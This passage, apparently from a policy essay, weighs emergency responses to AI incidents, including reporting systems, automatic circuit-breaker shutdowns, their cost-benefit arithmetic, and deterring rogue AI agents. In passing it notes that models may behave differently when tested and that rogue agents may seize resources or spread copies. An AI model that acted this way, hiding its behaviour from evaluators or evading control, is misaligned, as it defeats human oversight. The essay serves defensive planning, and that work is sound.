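They found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, and their main recommendations set none. Gruetzemacher's classes partly fill that gap, though he admits that the boundaries between them are unclear. Somani and colleagues call for "rapid and flexible" containment measures, but warn that even these may fail if an AI system controls substantial resources before anyone notices.

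By the decision rule, RAND's proposals on reporting and practice are easier to justify than most of the measures in Gruetzemacher's upper classes. They cost little, and they mainly improve officials' estimates of *p* and *L* before anyone has to choose a response. However, they also give an adversary new channels to corrupt. False incident reports could exhaust the people who read them, just as floods of vulnerability reports have exhausted volunteers, so a reporting system needs enough staff to sort them. Somani and colleagues also warn that models may behave differently when they are being tested, so a reassuring test could lead officials to underestimate the danger.

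### When the adversary knows the plan

Automatic shutdowns are the measure an adversary could most easily turn against the defender. Gruetzemacher wants a broken circuit-breaker to leave systems disconnected, which is right if the alternative is an uncontrolled AI. But then anyone who can break the monitoring software can cause a shutdown without imitating a dangerous agent.

Suppose each shutdown costs $10 million, and a real incident would do $2 billion of damage that the shutdown prevents. The circuit-breaker is worth having if more than one shutdown in 200 is for a real incident. If an attacker caused 1,000 false shutdowns for every real incident, the breaker would cost more than it saved, and the owners would probably turn it off. If it disconnected a smaller group of machines at $100,000 a time, the same 1,000 false alarms would cost $100 million, and the breaker would still be worth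 having. Small, quick shutdowns are therefore harder to exploit than big ones. Requiring two independent signals would also help, if one fault cannot produce both. As with spending caps, though, each extra condition gives a real attacker another way to avoid triggering the shutdown.

Restraint, however, can encourage more attacks. Suppose an attack does $10 million of damage and tracking down the people responsible would cost $30 million. Ignoring the attack saves that $30 million, but if the attackers conclude that they can safely strike five more times, five similar attacks would do $50 million of damage. A defender who considers each incident separately will miss that the chance of another attack depends partly on what attackers learn from the last response. Bin Laden drew such a lesson when American troops left Lebanon and Somalia.

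A defender can avoid both overspending and doing too little by limiting disruption to its own operations while putting serious effort into catching the attacker. For example, an airport can stay open when the risk allows while police search intensively for the drone's pilot, who then fails to shut the airport and may go to prison. Punishment might not deter a rogue AI agent, which may not fear prison or the loss of one copy among many. But finding the copies and closing the security holes they used would still make another attack harder, whatever the agent had learned from the defender's restraint.
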